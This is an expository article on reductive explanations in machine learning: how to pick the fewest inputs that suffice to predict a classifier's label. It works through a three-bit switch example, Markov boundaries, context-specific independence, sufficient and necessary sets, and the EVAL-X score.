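# Reductive explanations: naming the fewest inputs that predict a classifier's label

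## Explanations that select inputs, and what makes one reductive

In machine learning, a reductive explanation accounts for a classifier's prediction by listing a few of the measurements behind it, with their values. A classifier is a program that takes in a list of measurements and returns probabilities for some outcome. Many classifiers take in hundreds or thousands of measurements, and people who have to act on a prediction often want to know which few it depended on. Most of the theory concerns when a short list is enough to predict the outcome, and what goes wrong when a method has to return a list that is too short.

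*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a patient who arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A classifier predicts the probability of death from the patient's record, and a clinician asks which measurements that probability depended on. The paper uses this case because the answer can change from patient to patient. The result for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which image the clinician needs. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging shows how severe the disease is, and so how likely the patient is to die. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray might be the better guide.

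### Inputs, selections and explanations

Each variable given to the classifier is an input, called a "feature" in much of the literature. The vector of all inputs is x, the individual inputs are x1, x2 and so on, and y is the label to predict. The probability of the label given all the inputs is q(y | x). An explanation method is a rule e that takes x and returns a set v of inputs, written e(x) = v. That set is the selection, and x_v stands for the values of the inputs in it. The explanation is the selection together with those values, though researchers often call the rule an "explanation" as well.

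An explanation keeps the identity of the selected inputs as well as their values, because a value can be of little use until the reader knows what it measures. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a medical example in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a temperature of 110 °F is almost always fatal. For text, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, similarly define a rationale as a set of positions in a document together with the words at those positions. When an explanation records the selection, the choice of inputs can also carry information about the label beyond what their values provide.

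In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) bring 26 explanation methods into one framework and divide them into feature attribution, which gives every input a numerical score, and feature selection, which only marks each input as included or excluded. Selection is coarser, and it locates the relevant information without describing what the classifier did with it. Puli and colleagues concede this with the example of a model that correctly names Eileen Gu when a user asks who won the ski halfpipe at the X Games three years after her 2021 debut. A subset explanation might return the phrases about the debut and the halfpipe, which are the right phrases but don't show how the model got from them to a name.

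### The switch example

Puli and colleagues define a small distribution with the same structure as the chest-pain case. Its three input bits, x1, x2 and x3, are independent fair coin flips. When x3 = 1, the label y equals x1 with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. When x3 = 0, y equals x2 with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. Here x3 corresponds to troponin, x1 to the cardiac image and x2 to the chest X-ray.

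| x1 | x2 | x3 | Input that y usually copies | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | x2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x1 | 0.9 |

A switch input is an input, like x3, whose value determines which other inputs the label depends on. A regime is a part of the input space in which the label depends on one fixed set of inputs. The switch example has two regimes, one for each value of x3. The same pattern occurs outside medicine. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20 °C and on iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. Ordinary coffee sales affect profit all year.

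The eight rows are equally likely, so the probability of the label given only some of the inputs is the average over the rows that match those inputs. Four rows have x1 = 1, and their probabilities are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so q(y = 1 | x1 = 1) = 0.7. The four rows with x3 = 1 average 0.5. As with heart rate and temperature, the meaning of a selected value depends on which input it came from, since a 1 gives a probability of 0.7 if it came from x1 and 0.5 if it came from x3.

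### Measuring how well a few inputs predict

Everything that follows relies on a handful of ideas from probability and information theory, and the table supplies a number for each.

The log-probability score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label that occurred. Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores zero. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives a label a probability of 0.9 scores −0.105 when right and −2.303 when wrong. Someone who sees all three inputs can always give the more likely label a probability of 0.9, for an average of 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325. Someone who sees none of the inputs has to give each label 0.5 every time and averages −0.693. No forecast scores higher on average than the true conditional probability.

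Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains in the label. It is the negative of the best possible forecast's average score, so the label's entropy is 0.693 with no inputs known and 0.325 with all of them known. That remaining uncertainty is noise that no explanation can remove.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a forecast distribution is from the true one. Suppose that for x = (1, 0, 1), the probability of y = 1 is 0.9 given all the inputs and 0.7 given x1 alone. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116. Because the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it can test whether a set v of inputs is sufficient, meaning that their values predict the label as well as all the inputs do, so that q(y | x_v) = q(y | x).

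Ellinson and colleagues write the average divergence as the average of log q(y | x) minus the average of log q(y | x_v). The first average doesn't depend on the selection, so making the divergence small is the same as making the log-probability score from the selected values high. In the switch example, the first average is −0.325, and a forecaster who sees only x1 averages −0.611. The difference, 0.286, equals the average of the KL divergences over the eight rows.

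The mutual information between inputs and the label is how much knowing those inputs reduces the label's entropy. Knowing x1 lowers the label's entropy from 0.693 to 0.611, so the mutual information between x1 and the label y is 0.082. For all three inputs together, it is 0.368. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, a method that trains a selector to pick the inputs whose mutual information with the label is highest.

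Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. When x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.9 whatever x2 is, so x2 is irrelevant there. The switch input, x3, has zero mutual information with the label on its own, because the probability is 0.5 for either value of x3. But once x1 = 1 is known, learning x3 changes the probability to 0.9 or 0.5. A method that scored inputs one at a time would discard x3, even though the whole example depends on it.

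### What makes an explanation reductive

An explanation is reductive when some rule limits it to few inputs. Without such a rule, the full set of inputs is a trivial solution, because it always suffices to predict the label, as Bassan, Elboher and colleagues note in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026). (Philosophers of science use "reductive explanation" differently, to mean explaining a whole by the workings of its parts.)

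Let u(v) stand for how well the values in v predict the label in the case at hand, for example by expected log-probability, and let |v| be the number of inputs in v. Covert and colleagues show that existing methods impose brevity in three ways:

- a size limit, where the method finds the v with the highest u(v) among sets with |v| ≤ k (some methods require exactly k);
- a charge per input, where it finds the v with the highest u(v) − λ|v|;
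- a sufficiency threshold, where it finds the v with the fewest inputs among sets with u(v) ≥ t.

A size limit is the easiest to state, and L2X has the user set the number, k. But different cases may need different numbers of inputs. Ellinson and colleagues found this problem on a standard synthetic benchmark, where five inputs matter on one side of a switch and three on the other. Even a good method will name two irrelevant inputs in the three-input cases if it must always return five.

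With a penalty of λ per input, the size can vary from case to case, because an extra input is included only if it raises u(v) by more than λ. Jethani and colleagues treat the size limit and the penalty as two forms of the same constrained problem, and both do trade prediction against size. But the user has to choose the limit in one case and λ in the other. Most people can say how many measurements they are willing to read, but it is harder to say whether a gain of 0.05 in log-probability justifies reading one more.

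A threshold sets how good the prediction must be. Carter and colleagues consider a model that makes a decision whenever its output reaches some level τ. They look for the smallest set of inputs that keeps the output at or above τ after they replace every other input with its average value. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use a threshold δ on the probability that the predicted class stays the same when the other inputs vary. At δ = 1, the class must never change. For x = (1, 0, 1) in the switch example, x1 alone gives y = 1 a probability of 0.7. That is enough for a threshold of 0.65, but a threshold of 0.8 requires x3 as well.

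Small size and sufficiency are separate requirements, and they can conflict. An explanation may need many inputs to meet a sufficiency threshold, and limiting its size can make the prediction worse. In the switch example, no one-input explanation is sufficient for any row, because a single input never gives the likelier label a probability above 0.7, while the full inputs give it 0.9. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and Trienes, 2022) also lists compactness and correctness separately among its twelve properties to check in an explanation.

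People usually want small explanations because their attention is limited. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models a decision-maker who can take in at most k items from a case, such as a doctor for whom an algorithm highlights parts of a patient's file. The doctor still makes the decision, can combine the highlighted items with private knowledge, and can check each one against the record. Another reason is that a classifier with 30 inputs has over a billion subsets of inputs, and nobody can read a full account of how it behaves on all of them.

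There is less evidence that shorter explanations are better for human readers than the idea's popularity suggests. Bassan, Huang and Katz say the literature commonly assumes that smaller explanations are more meaningful, and Guo and Spiess take the limit k as given without measuring it. Guo and Spiess do find one advantage of brevity unrelated to attention. In a simulation with housing data from Minneapolis–St. Paul, ten features chosen separately for each home led to better decisions than all 43 available features did. The simulated reader was a statistical model that represented the housing market imperfectly, so the result doesn't show that shorter explanations help people.

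An extra input can make a reader's prediction worse in a particular case, even if the reader knows the correct conditional probabilities. For x = (1, 0, 0), the true probability that y = 1 is 0.1. A reader who sees no inputs predicts 0.5, while a reader who sees only x1 = 1 predicts 0.7, which is further from the truth. Seeing x1 improves predictions on average across all eight rows, but not in this one. This is a reason to treat k as the maximum number of inputs to name rather than a required number.

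### Smallest sets, irreducible sets, and one set for everyone

"Minimal" has two meanings in this literature. A set of inputs that meets the requirement is smallest if no other such set has fewer members, and irreducible if none of its proper subsets meets the requirement. Bassan, Huang and Katz call these cardinally-minimal and subset-minimal. Every smallest set is irreducible, but an irreducible set can be much larger than the smallest one.

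A different rule on three bits shows that an irreducible set is not always the smallest. Let the classifier output 1 if x1 = 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1, and consider the case (1, 1, 1). Fixing x1 = 1 guarantees the output, so {x1} is the smallest sufficient set. Fixing both x2 and x3 at 1 also guarantees it, but fixing only one of them does not. The set {x2, x3} is therefore irreducible, even though it has twice as many inputs as {x1}.

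The sufficient set a method finds can depend on the arbitrary order in which it tests inputs. The standard procedure, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues describe, starts with all the inputs and tries to delete them one by one, keeping an input only if the remaining ones would not guarantee the output without it. If it tries x1 first, the deletion succeeds because x2 and x3 still guarantee the output. Neither of those can then be deleted, so the procedure returns {x2, x3}. If it tries x3 first, then x2, it returns {x1}.

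Carter and colleagues' search also works backwards from the full set, and its guarantee is weaker than irreducibility. They define their target as the smallest adequate set but prove only that no single input can be dropped from the result. A model's output can fall below the threshold when one input is removed and rise back above it when a second is removed too, so the returned set may still contain a smaller adequate set.

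A separate choice is whether to look for one set of inputs that serves every case or a new set for each case. Looking for one set is ordinary feature selection, which statisticians have long studied. *MinShap* (2026) states when such a set predicts as well as all the inputs. If only the true probabilities minimise the loss, as with the log score, and the class of models is rich enough, this happens exactly when the label is conditionally independent of the remaining inputs given the set. This condition is demanding because it has to hold across the whole population. In the switch example, only the full set of three inputs meets it, though two are enough for any one case.

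The clinician with the chest-pain patient wants a set of inputs chosen for that case. Ellinson and colleagues make the same argument about diagnosis generally, since the path to a diagnosis can differ between patients. In the housing simulation by Guo and Spiess, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. But a fixed selection is safer in one respect, because the choice of inputs is the same for every case and so can't reveal anything about the label.

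### Explaining the data or explaining a model

A data explanation finds the inputs that predict labels observed in the world, such as whether a patient died. A model explanation finds the inputs that predict a classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. Puli and colleagues observe that papers often mix up the two. To separate them, they keep the same definition of a sufficient set, log-probability score and three ways of limiting size, and change only the distribution q(y, x). For a data explanation, q(y, x) is the population distribution. For a model explanation, the inputs still come from the population, but the label follows the classifier's own probabilities.

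The answers can be quite different, though. Suppose the data follow the switch example, but the hospital's classifier ignores x2 and x3 and gives y = 1 a probability of 0.7 when x1 = 1 and 0.3 when x1 = 0. Then {x1} is sufficient in every row as an explanation of the classifier but in no row as an explanation of the data, where the KL divergence ranges from 0.116 to 0.794. Someone auditing the classifier should want the first answer, but it would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know what predicts death.

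Correlated inputs complicate explanations further. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal among this hospital's patients. Then x2 = 1 also predicts an output of 0.7, so {x2} passes the sufficiency test even though the classifier never uses x2. An auditor can detect this by holding x2 at 1 and varying x1 independently. The average output is then 0.5, and {x2} fails.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) named this choice while studying Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. It argues that neither option is right in general. Covert and colleagues, however, argue that averaging over the missing inputs as they occur alongside the known ones is the only approach that fits the standard axioms of probability. This is also how q(y | x_v) works above. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes practical drawbacks of both options. Varying inputs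 independently tests the classifier on combinations that never arise in practice, such as contradictory scans of one patient when real scans never conflict. Respecting the correlations requires estimating how the inputs occur together, and any error in that estimate carries into the explanation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues examine two applications, credit risk and biological discovery, and find that a different option works better in each. A person who is denied a loan has reason to ask which inputs the bank's model uses, because changing anything else will not change its decision. A biologist searching for genes linked to a disease is interested in the disease itself, and may want to know about a gene even if the model used a correlated one instead.

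## How conditional independence shows which inputs suffice

A single set of inputs suffices for every case if, given their values, the label is independent of all the other inputs.

### Markov blankets and the Markov boundary

A set with this property is a Markov blanket of the label. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988, in work on probabilistic networks. A label can have many blankets, and the full set of inputs is always one of them, as Yu, Guo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Causality-based Feature Selection*. A Markov boundary is a blanket that contains no smaller blanket.

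Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of facts about lung cancer. The boundary of lung cancer has five members: two causes (smoking and genetics), two effects (coughing and fatigue), and allergy, which is another cause of coughing. Given those five, everything else in the network is irrelevant to predicting lung cancer. For example, yellow fingers can be correlated with lung cancer in patient records, but if the stains come only from cigarettes, they add no information about lung cancer once a doctor knows that the patient smokes.

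Allergy is the least obvious member, because on its own it is independent of lung cancer. It matters because it can also cause a cough, so knowing that a patient has an allergy makes the cough weaker evidence of cancer. The switch input x3 similarly helps only alongside another input.

If a label has only one boundary, that boundary is the smallest set of inputs that suffices for all cases. Any set that suffices for all cases is a blanket, and removing its unneeded inputs one at a time eventually leaves a boundary. Since there is only one boundary, every blanket contains it, so no blanket can be smaller.

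Koller and Sahami (1996), in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, introduced Markov blankets to input selection for classifiers. They argued for eliminating an input if it gives little or no information beyond what the remaining inputs provide. This rule removes both irrelevant inputs and redundant ones, which are informative but repeat what other inputs supply. Their algorithm only approximates the rule, and Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, note that it may not find the true Markov boundary.

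### When there is only one boundary

Pearl proved that the boundary is unique when the distribution is strictly positive, or roughly, when every combination of values has some chance of occurring. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) shows that the boundary is still unique if every combination of input values is possible, even if some labels are impossible for some inputs. This weaker condition matters for explaining classifiers because many of them always give the same label to a given input, which violates Pearl's condition.

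The proof shows that the overlap of two blankets is also a blanket. Suppose the inputs are r, s and t, and that {s, t} and {r, s} are both blankets. Changing r alone never changes the probability of the label, because {s, t} is a blanket, and neither does changing t alone, because {r, s} is a blanket. If every combination of values can occur, we can get from any values of r and t to any others by changing r and then t, and the probability stays the same at each step. The probability therefore depends only on s, so {s} is a blanket.

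Duplicated inputs break this argument. Suppose a record contains a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the label depends on nothing else. Each reading alone is a Markov blanket, but the two have no overlap, and the empty set is not a blanket. The proof fails because one reading can't change while the other stays fixed. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, similarly explain that the best subset need not be unique because either of two perfectly correlated inputs can replace the other.

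A label can have boundaries of different sizes. Suppose one input is a whole number from 0 to 3, two more inputs are its binary digits, and the label depends on the number. The number alone is a boundary, and so is the pair of digits. An irreducible set is therefore not always a smallest one, even among sets that must work for the whole population.

Biologists face this problem when they look for a molecular signature, a set of genes or other molecules that predicts a trait or disease. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (2010) proves that the signatures that predict as well as possible and contain nothing redundant are exactly the Markov boundaries. When there are several boundaries, two laboratories can publish different gene lists that are both correct. Tsamardinos, Borboudakis and colleagues (2017), in *Massively-Parallel Feature Selection for Big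 Data*, observe that researchers have studied how to find one such set far more than how to find all of them.

Nilsson and colleagues argue that exact duplicates are rare in practice, because measurement noise makes most real distributions strictly positive. A strictly positive distribution has a unique boundary, though not always a short one. For example, if a label depends on the true temperature, two thermometers with independent errors both belong to its boundary, because their average is more accurate than either reading, though a clinician would lose little by seeing only one of them.

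Another common condition for uniqueness is faithfulness, which requires every conditional independence in the data to follow from the network of direct dependencies. Yu and colleagues state that the boundary is then unique and consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The switch example is not faithful, because x3 directly affects y but is independent of it when no other input is conditioned on. Algorithms that rely on a direct cause staying dependent on the label, whatever else they condition on, would discard x3. Pearl's theorem still guarantees a single boundary, because each of the eight rows has probability 1/8 and the example is therefore strictly positive.

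### Strong and weak relevance

Kohavi and John sort inputs by whether a predictor can do without them. An input is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the best possible prediction worse, so the label depends on it even given all the other inputs. An input is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some subset of the other inputs would improve the prediction. Any other input is irrelevant.

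Kohavi and John's main example has five bits, a to e. Bit d is always the opposite of b, bit e is always the opposite of c, and the label is a XOR b, which is 1 only when a and b differ. Bit a is strongly relevant. Bits b and d are weakly relevant because either one can replace the other. Bits c and e are irrelevant. The boundaries are {a, b} and {a, d}. Kohavi and John applied four existing definitions of relevance to this example, and the results ranged from no relevant inputs to all five.

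The same thing happens when programmers turn a category such as colour into yes-or-no inputs, one for each colour, which is a common step in preparing data. Any one of these inputs follows from the others, so none is strongly relevant, even if colour matters a great deal.

For strictly positive distributions, Nilsson and colleagues prove that the boundary consists of exactly the strongly relevant inputs. This makes the boundary much easier to find, because a search only has to test whether the label depends on each input given all the others. Without strict positivity, a search might have to test every subset of the inputs.

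In the switch example, each of these tests comes down to finding two rows that differ in a single input and have different probabilities:

- For x1, changing (0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 1) raises the probability that y = 1 from 0.1 to 0.9.
- For x2, changing (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) does the same.
- For x3, changing (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1) does the same.

All three inputs are strongly relevant, so the boundary is {x1, x2, x3}. In their simulations, Puli and colleagues add two more coin flips, x4 and x5, that never affect the label. Changing either one doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the boundary still contains only three of the five inputs.

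Nilsson and colleagues also show that ignoring weakly relevant inputs can make a classifier more accurate. They built a distribution with five strongly relevant inputs and a noisy copy of each, then trained linear classifiers on samples of 10 to 100 cases. Classifiers trained on only the five originals made fewer errors than those trained on all ten inputs. The copies added no information, and with so few cases they made learning harder.

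Predicting the probability of a label can require more inputs than guessing the label. Kohavi and John wrote that an ideal classifier must use every strongly relevant input. Nilsson and colleagues give a counterexample with a single input x between 0 and 1, where the probability of a positive label is x/2. The input is strongly relevant because it changes the probability. But the probability never exceeds 0.5, so a classifier that only has to guess the label can ignore x and always guess negative. A sufficient set, as defined here, has to preserve the probability, so it must include x.

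All of these definitions refer to the true distribution, so inputs that appear to suffice in a finite sample may not actually suffice. Kohavi and John describe an algorithm that searches for the fewest inputs that determine the label for every case in the training data. If the medical records include social security numbers, the algorithm picks only that number, because no two patients share one, but the number doesn't help predict a new patient's label.

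### Independence that holds in only one regime

The boundary of the switch example contains three inputs, although the label never copies more than one input at a time. To state that x2 is irrelevant when x3 = 1, one needs a form of independence that can hold for one value of an input and fail for another. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996) define it in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*. A context is an assignment of particular values to some of the variables. Two sets of variables, X and Y, are independent given the variables Z and the context c if

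P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c)

for all values of Y and Z that can occur together with c. The variables in Z may take any value, while those in the context have fixed values.

The switch example contains two independences of this kind:

- q(y | x1, x2, x3 = 1) = q(y | x1, x3 = 1)
- q(y | x1, x2, x3 = 0) = q(y | x2, x3 = 0)

The first equation makes {x1, x3} sufficient when x3 = 1, and the second makes {x2, x3} sufficient when x3 = 0.

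The switch input has to be in both pairs because each equation holds only if we know which regime applies. Someone who sees x1 = 1 without x3 cannot tell whether y copies x1, and has to predict 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9. Puli and colleagues write, in their general description of switch inputs, that q(y | x) = q(y | x_U) when the switch is on, where U is the set of inputs that matter in that regime. Taken literally, this leaves out the switch and would make {x1} sufficient when x3 = 1, but their formula for the simulations correctly includes x3 in both regimes.

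An ordinary network diagram can't show independences of this kind, because a missing arrow means an input is irrelevant for all values of the others. The diagram for the switch example therefore needs arrows from all three inputs to y. Boutilier and colleagues represent these independences by storing each variable's probabilities in a tree. For the switch example, the tree tests x3, then tests x1 if x3 = 1 or x2 if x3 = 0. This tree has four endpoints, while the full table has eight rows. The inputs tested on the way to an endpoint form a sufficient set for the cases that end there.

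They also prove that an input is irrelevant in a context if no path compatible with that context tests it. The converse does not hold, because the order of the tests can hide an independence. Suppose x1 = x2 = 1. The probability that y = 1 is then 0.9 for either value of x3, so the switch, x3, is irrelevant. But this tree tests x3 on every path, so its shape alone does not show that x3 is irrelevant.

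### Why the other inputs belong in the condition

Independence in a regime is not enough to show that a set of inputs suffices there. In an appendix, Puli and colleagues list three independences for the switch example: y is independent of x3, y is independent of x2 given x3 = 1, and y is independent of x1 given x3 = 0. They conclude from these that x2 can be left out when x3 = 1 and x1 when x3 = 0. This is true of their example, but it doesn't follow from the three independences.

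The conclusion requires y to be independent of x2 given x1 and x3 = 1. If we don't condition on x1, independence shows only that x2 doesn't predict the label by itself when x3 = 1. x2 could still determine the label in combination with x1.

The three listed independences can all hold even when x1 and x3 don't suffice to predict the label. Suppose instead that y = x1 XOR x2 for the same three fair bits. The independences hold because the probability that y = 1 stays at 0.5 when a reader learns x3, learns x2 along with x3 = 1, or learns x1 along with x3 = 0. But for x = (1, 0, 1) the label is 1, and a reader who sees only x1 and x3 gives it a probability of 0.5, the same as a reader who sees no inputs.

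The result for the switch example still holds because the example is defined so that y depends only on x1 and random noise when x3 = 1, which directly gives the stronger independence. The definition by Boutilier and colleagues also prevents the mistake because it lists the variables Z separately from the context. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) adopts the same definition and gives examples with and without extra variables in the condition.

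Search methods can have the same problem. A forward search starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the one that improves the prediction most. With y = x1 XOR x2, it stops immediately because no single input helps. It succeeds on the switch example because x1 and x2 each help on their own, and x3 becomes useful after that. A backward search, which starts with all the inputs and deletes redundant ones, keeps the right inputs in both examples. Nilsson and colleagues prove that, given enough data from any strictly positive distribution, a simple backward search finds the inputs an ideal classifier needs.

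### The smallest sufficient sets for all eight inputs

Neither the empty set nor any single input suffices in any row, so the next sets to check are the pairs. The table shows the probability that y = 1 given all the inputs and given each pair.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | All inputs | {x1, x3} | {x2, x3} | {x1, x2} | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | {x2, x3} or {x1, x2} |
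| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | {x1, x3} or {x1, x2} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | {x2, x3} |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | {x1, x3} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | {x2, x3} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | {x1, x3} |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | {x2, x3} or {x1, x2} |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | {x1, x3} or {x1, x2} |

Two inputs are enough in every row. When x1 and x2 differ, the only pair that is enough is the switch and the input that y copies. When x1 and x2 are equal, {x1, x2} is also enough, because y usually takes the same value whichever input it copies. In the chest-pain case, this would be a patient whose cardiac image and chest X-ray point to the same outcome, so the troponin result doesn't affect the prediction.

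The best explanation is therefore not unique. Each of four rows offers a choice of two pairs, so sixteen different rules always return a smallest sufficient set. Puli and colleagues give only the rule that always includes x3, which they describe as optimal. The other fifteen predict the label equally well. There may still be reasons other than sufficiency to prefer the pair with the switch, since it names the inputs that produced the label.

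Pearl's theorem covers only sets that suffice in every case, so this example is consistent with it even though the distribution is strictly positive. For x = (1, 1, 1), both {x1, x3} and {x1, x2} suffice, but their overlap, {x1}, gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. The theorem's proof relies on changing the values of inputs one after another, while an explanation of a single patient holds those values fixed.

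In a single case, a set of inputs can also match the full prediction by coincidence. Suppose the inputs are two fair bits, and the probability of a positive label is 0.5 for (1, 1), 0.9 for (1, 0) and 0.3 whenever the first bit is 0. The overall average is 0.5, so the empty set gives the right probability for (1, 1), even though both inputs matter. Adding the first bit moves the prediction from the correct 0.5 to 0.7. Context-specific independence rules out these coincidences because it requires the probability to stay the same for all values of the inputs left out. Every sufficient pair in the table passes this stricter test.

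### Sufficient inputs and necessary inputs

A sufficient set preserves the prediction on its own, but the inputs left out may also be informative. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines sufficiency and necessity separately. A set is sufficient, up to an error ε, if the average prediction with its values fixed is within ε of the full prediction. It is necessary if the average prediction from all the other inputs is within ε of the baseline, which is the prediction with no inputs.

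Bharti and colleagues connect sufficiency and necessity to conditional independence. Suppose that the model outputs the true expected label and that averages over missing inputs use their true distribution given the known ones. A set of inputs is then sufficient for a given case if, once those inputs are known, learning the rest barely changes the expected label. The set is necessary if knowing only the rest barely changes the expected label from its value when no inputs are known.

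In the switch example with x = (1, 0, 1), only the full set of inputs is both sufficient and necessary. The pair {x1, x3} is sufficient but not necessary, because the remaining input, x2 = 0, moves the probability from the baseline of 0.5 to 0.3. The pair {x1, x2} is necessary, because x3 alone leaves the probability at 0.5, but it is not sufficient, because the pair also leaves the probability at 0.5.

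For x = (1, 1, 1), {x1, x2} is both sufficient and necessary. The pair {x1, x3} is also sufficient, but it is not necessary, because x2 = 1 alone gives 0.7. Requiring both properties therefore selects the pair that omits the switch, x3. Necessity depends on how well the left-out inputs predict the label by themselves, and a switch by itself does not help predict it.

Bharti and colleagues balance the two aims by minimising a weighted sum of the sufficiency error and the necessity error. With equal weights and a limit of two inputs, the best choice for (1, 1, 1) is {x1, x2}, with a score of 0. For (1, 0, 1), {x1} and {x1, x3} tie at 0.1, because {x1} is necessary but not sufficient and {x1, x3} is sufficient but not necessary. In their experiment on census data, the chosen inputs changed considerably as more weight shifted from necessity to sufficiency.

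A sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one input if the error ε is less than half the distance between the prediction and the baseline, and if one of the sets keeps its property whenever more inputs are added to it. Suppose the sufficient set keeps its property and the two sets share no inputs. The inputs outside the necessary set then include the whole sufficient set, so their prediction must be within ε of the full prediction. It must also be within ε of the baseline, because the set left out is necessary. Both can't be true when ε is less than half the distance between the full prediction and the baseline.

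Bharti and colleagues examined the sufficient and necessary regions for a classifier that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans they show, the sufficient regions covered one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, because one clear bleed is enough for a positive prediction. The necessary regions included at least part of every bleed, since any bleed left visible would still have led to a positive prediction. A radiologist who used the sufficient region to map the damage would miss some of it.

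A second experiment used photographs of celebrities and a classifier for smiles, and the sufficient region was the mouth. But when the researchers kept everything except the mouth and generated new faces to match, the faces still smiled, because other features, such as dimples and the eyes, indicated a smile. The necessary region included both the mouth and those features, and about half of the faces generated without this region had no smile. Several popular explanation methods found sufficient regions in both experiments, but none reliably found necessary ones.

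An input can also be called necessary, or indispensable, if it belongs to every sufficient set. In the switch example, x1 and x3 are indispensable for (1, 0, 1), but only x1 is for (1, 1, 1). *Select Small Non‐Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* (2026) applies a similar idea to a whole population, treating the variables that appear in all equivalent Markov boundaries as the most plausible causes of survival. If the study did not measure some common cause, a few of these variables may not be causes, but they are still indispensable for prediction. When inputs are duplicated, there may be no indispensable variables, even if the label is perfectly predictable.

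Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that the link to conditional independence holds only with the true conditional distribution, which is hard to learn when there are many inputs.

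## Deriving the best explanation, with and without a size limit

In the switch example, two inputs predict the label as well as all three do, but no single input ever does. A reader who can take in only one input still wants the most useful one. Choosing it requires a score that can compare explanations even when none is sufficient.

### The EVAL-X score

Jethani and colleagues introduced a score called EVAL-X, which measures how well the selected values predict the label. In the log-probability form that Puli and colleagues use, it is

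EVAL-X(e) = average over cases (x, y) of log q(y | x_v), where v = e(x).

The rule e selects inputs from each case, and the case's score is the log probability of its actual label given the selected values. The EVAL-X score is the average of these scores over the population. Higher is better, and the score can't exceed zero.

The probability q(y | x_v) comes from every case that shares the selected values, including cases where the rule would select something else. For example, the rule that selects x1 when x3 = 1 and x2 when x3 = 0 returns x1 = 1 for x = (1, 0, 1). EVAL-X then uses 0.7, the probability that y = 1 across all four rows with x1 = 1. A reader who knew the rule could infer from the selection of x1 that x3 = 1, which makes the probability 0.9, but EVAL-X does not use that inference.

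### How far an explanation falls short of the maximum

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation's shortfall from the highest possible EVAL-X score is an average KL divergence. The argument has four steps.

1. Fix the inputs x and let v = e(x). The label follows q(y | x), so the expected score for this x is the sum over labels of q(y | x) log q(y | x_v).
2. If the rule selected every input, the expected score would be the sum of q(y | x) log q(y | x). No forecast scores higher on average than the true probability, so no selection can do better for this x.
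3. Subtract the first sum from the second. The result is the sum of q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / q(y | x_v)], which is the KL divergence between q(y | x) and q(y | x_v).
4. Average over all x.

This gives

maximum EVAL-X − EVAL-X(e) = average over x of KL(q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x_v)), where v = e(x).

The maximum is the negative of the entropy that remains when all the inputs are known. In the switch example it is −0.325. For a classifier that always gives the same label to the same inputs, no entropy remains and the maximum is zero.

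The first step requires that the rule use only x. A rule that also used the label could exceed the stated maximum. For x = (1, 0, 1), it could select {x1, x3} when y = 1, which gives that label a probability of 0.9, and {x2} when y = 0, which gives that label a probability of 0.7. Its expected score would be 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.7 = −0.130, well above −0.325. The result therefore covers explanations of a prediction, but not explanations that someone writes after learning the outcome.

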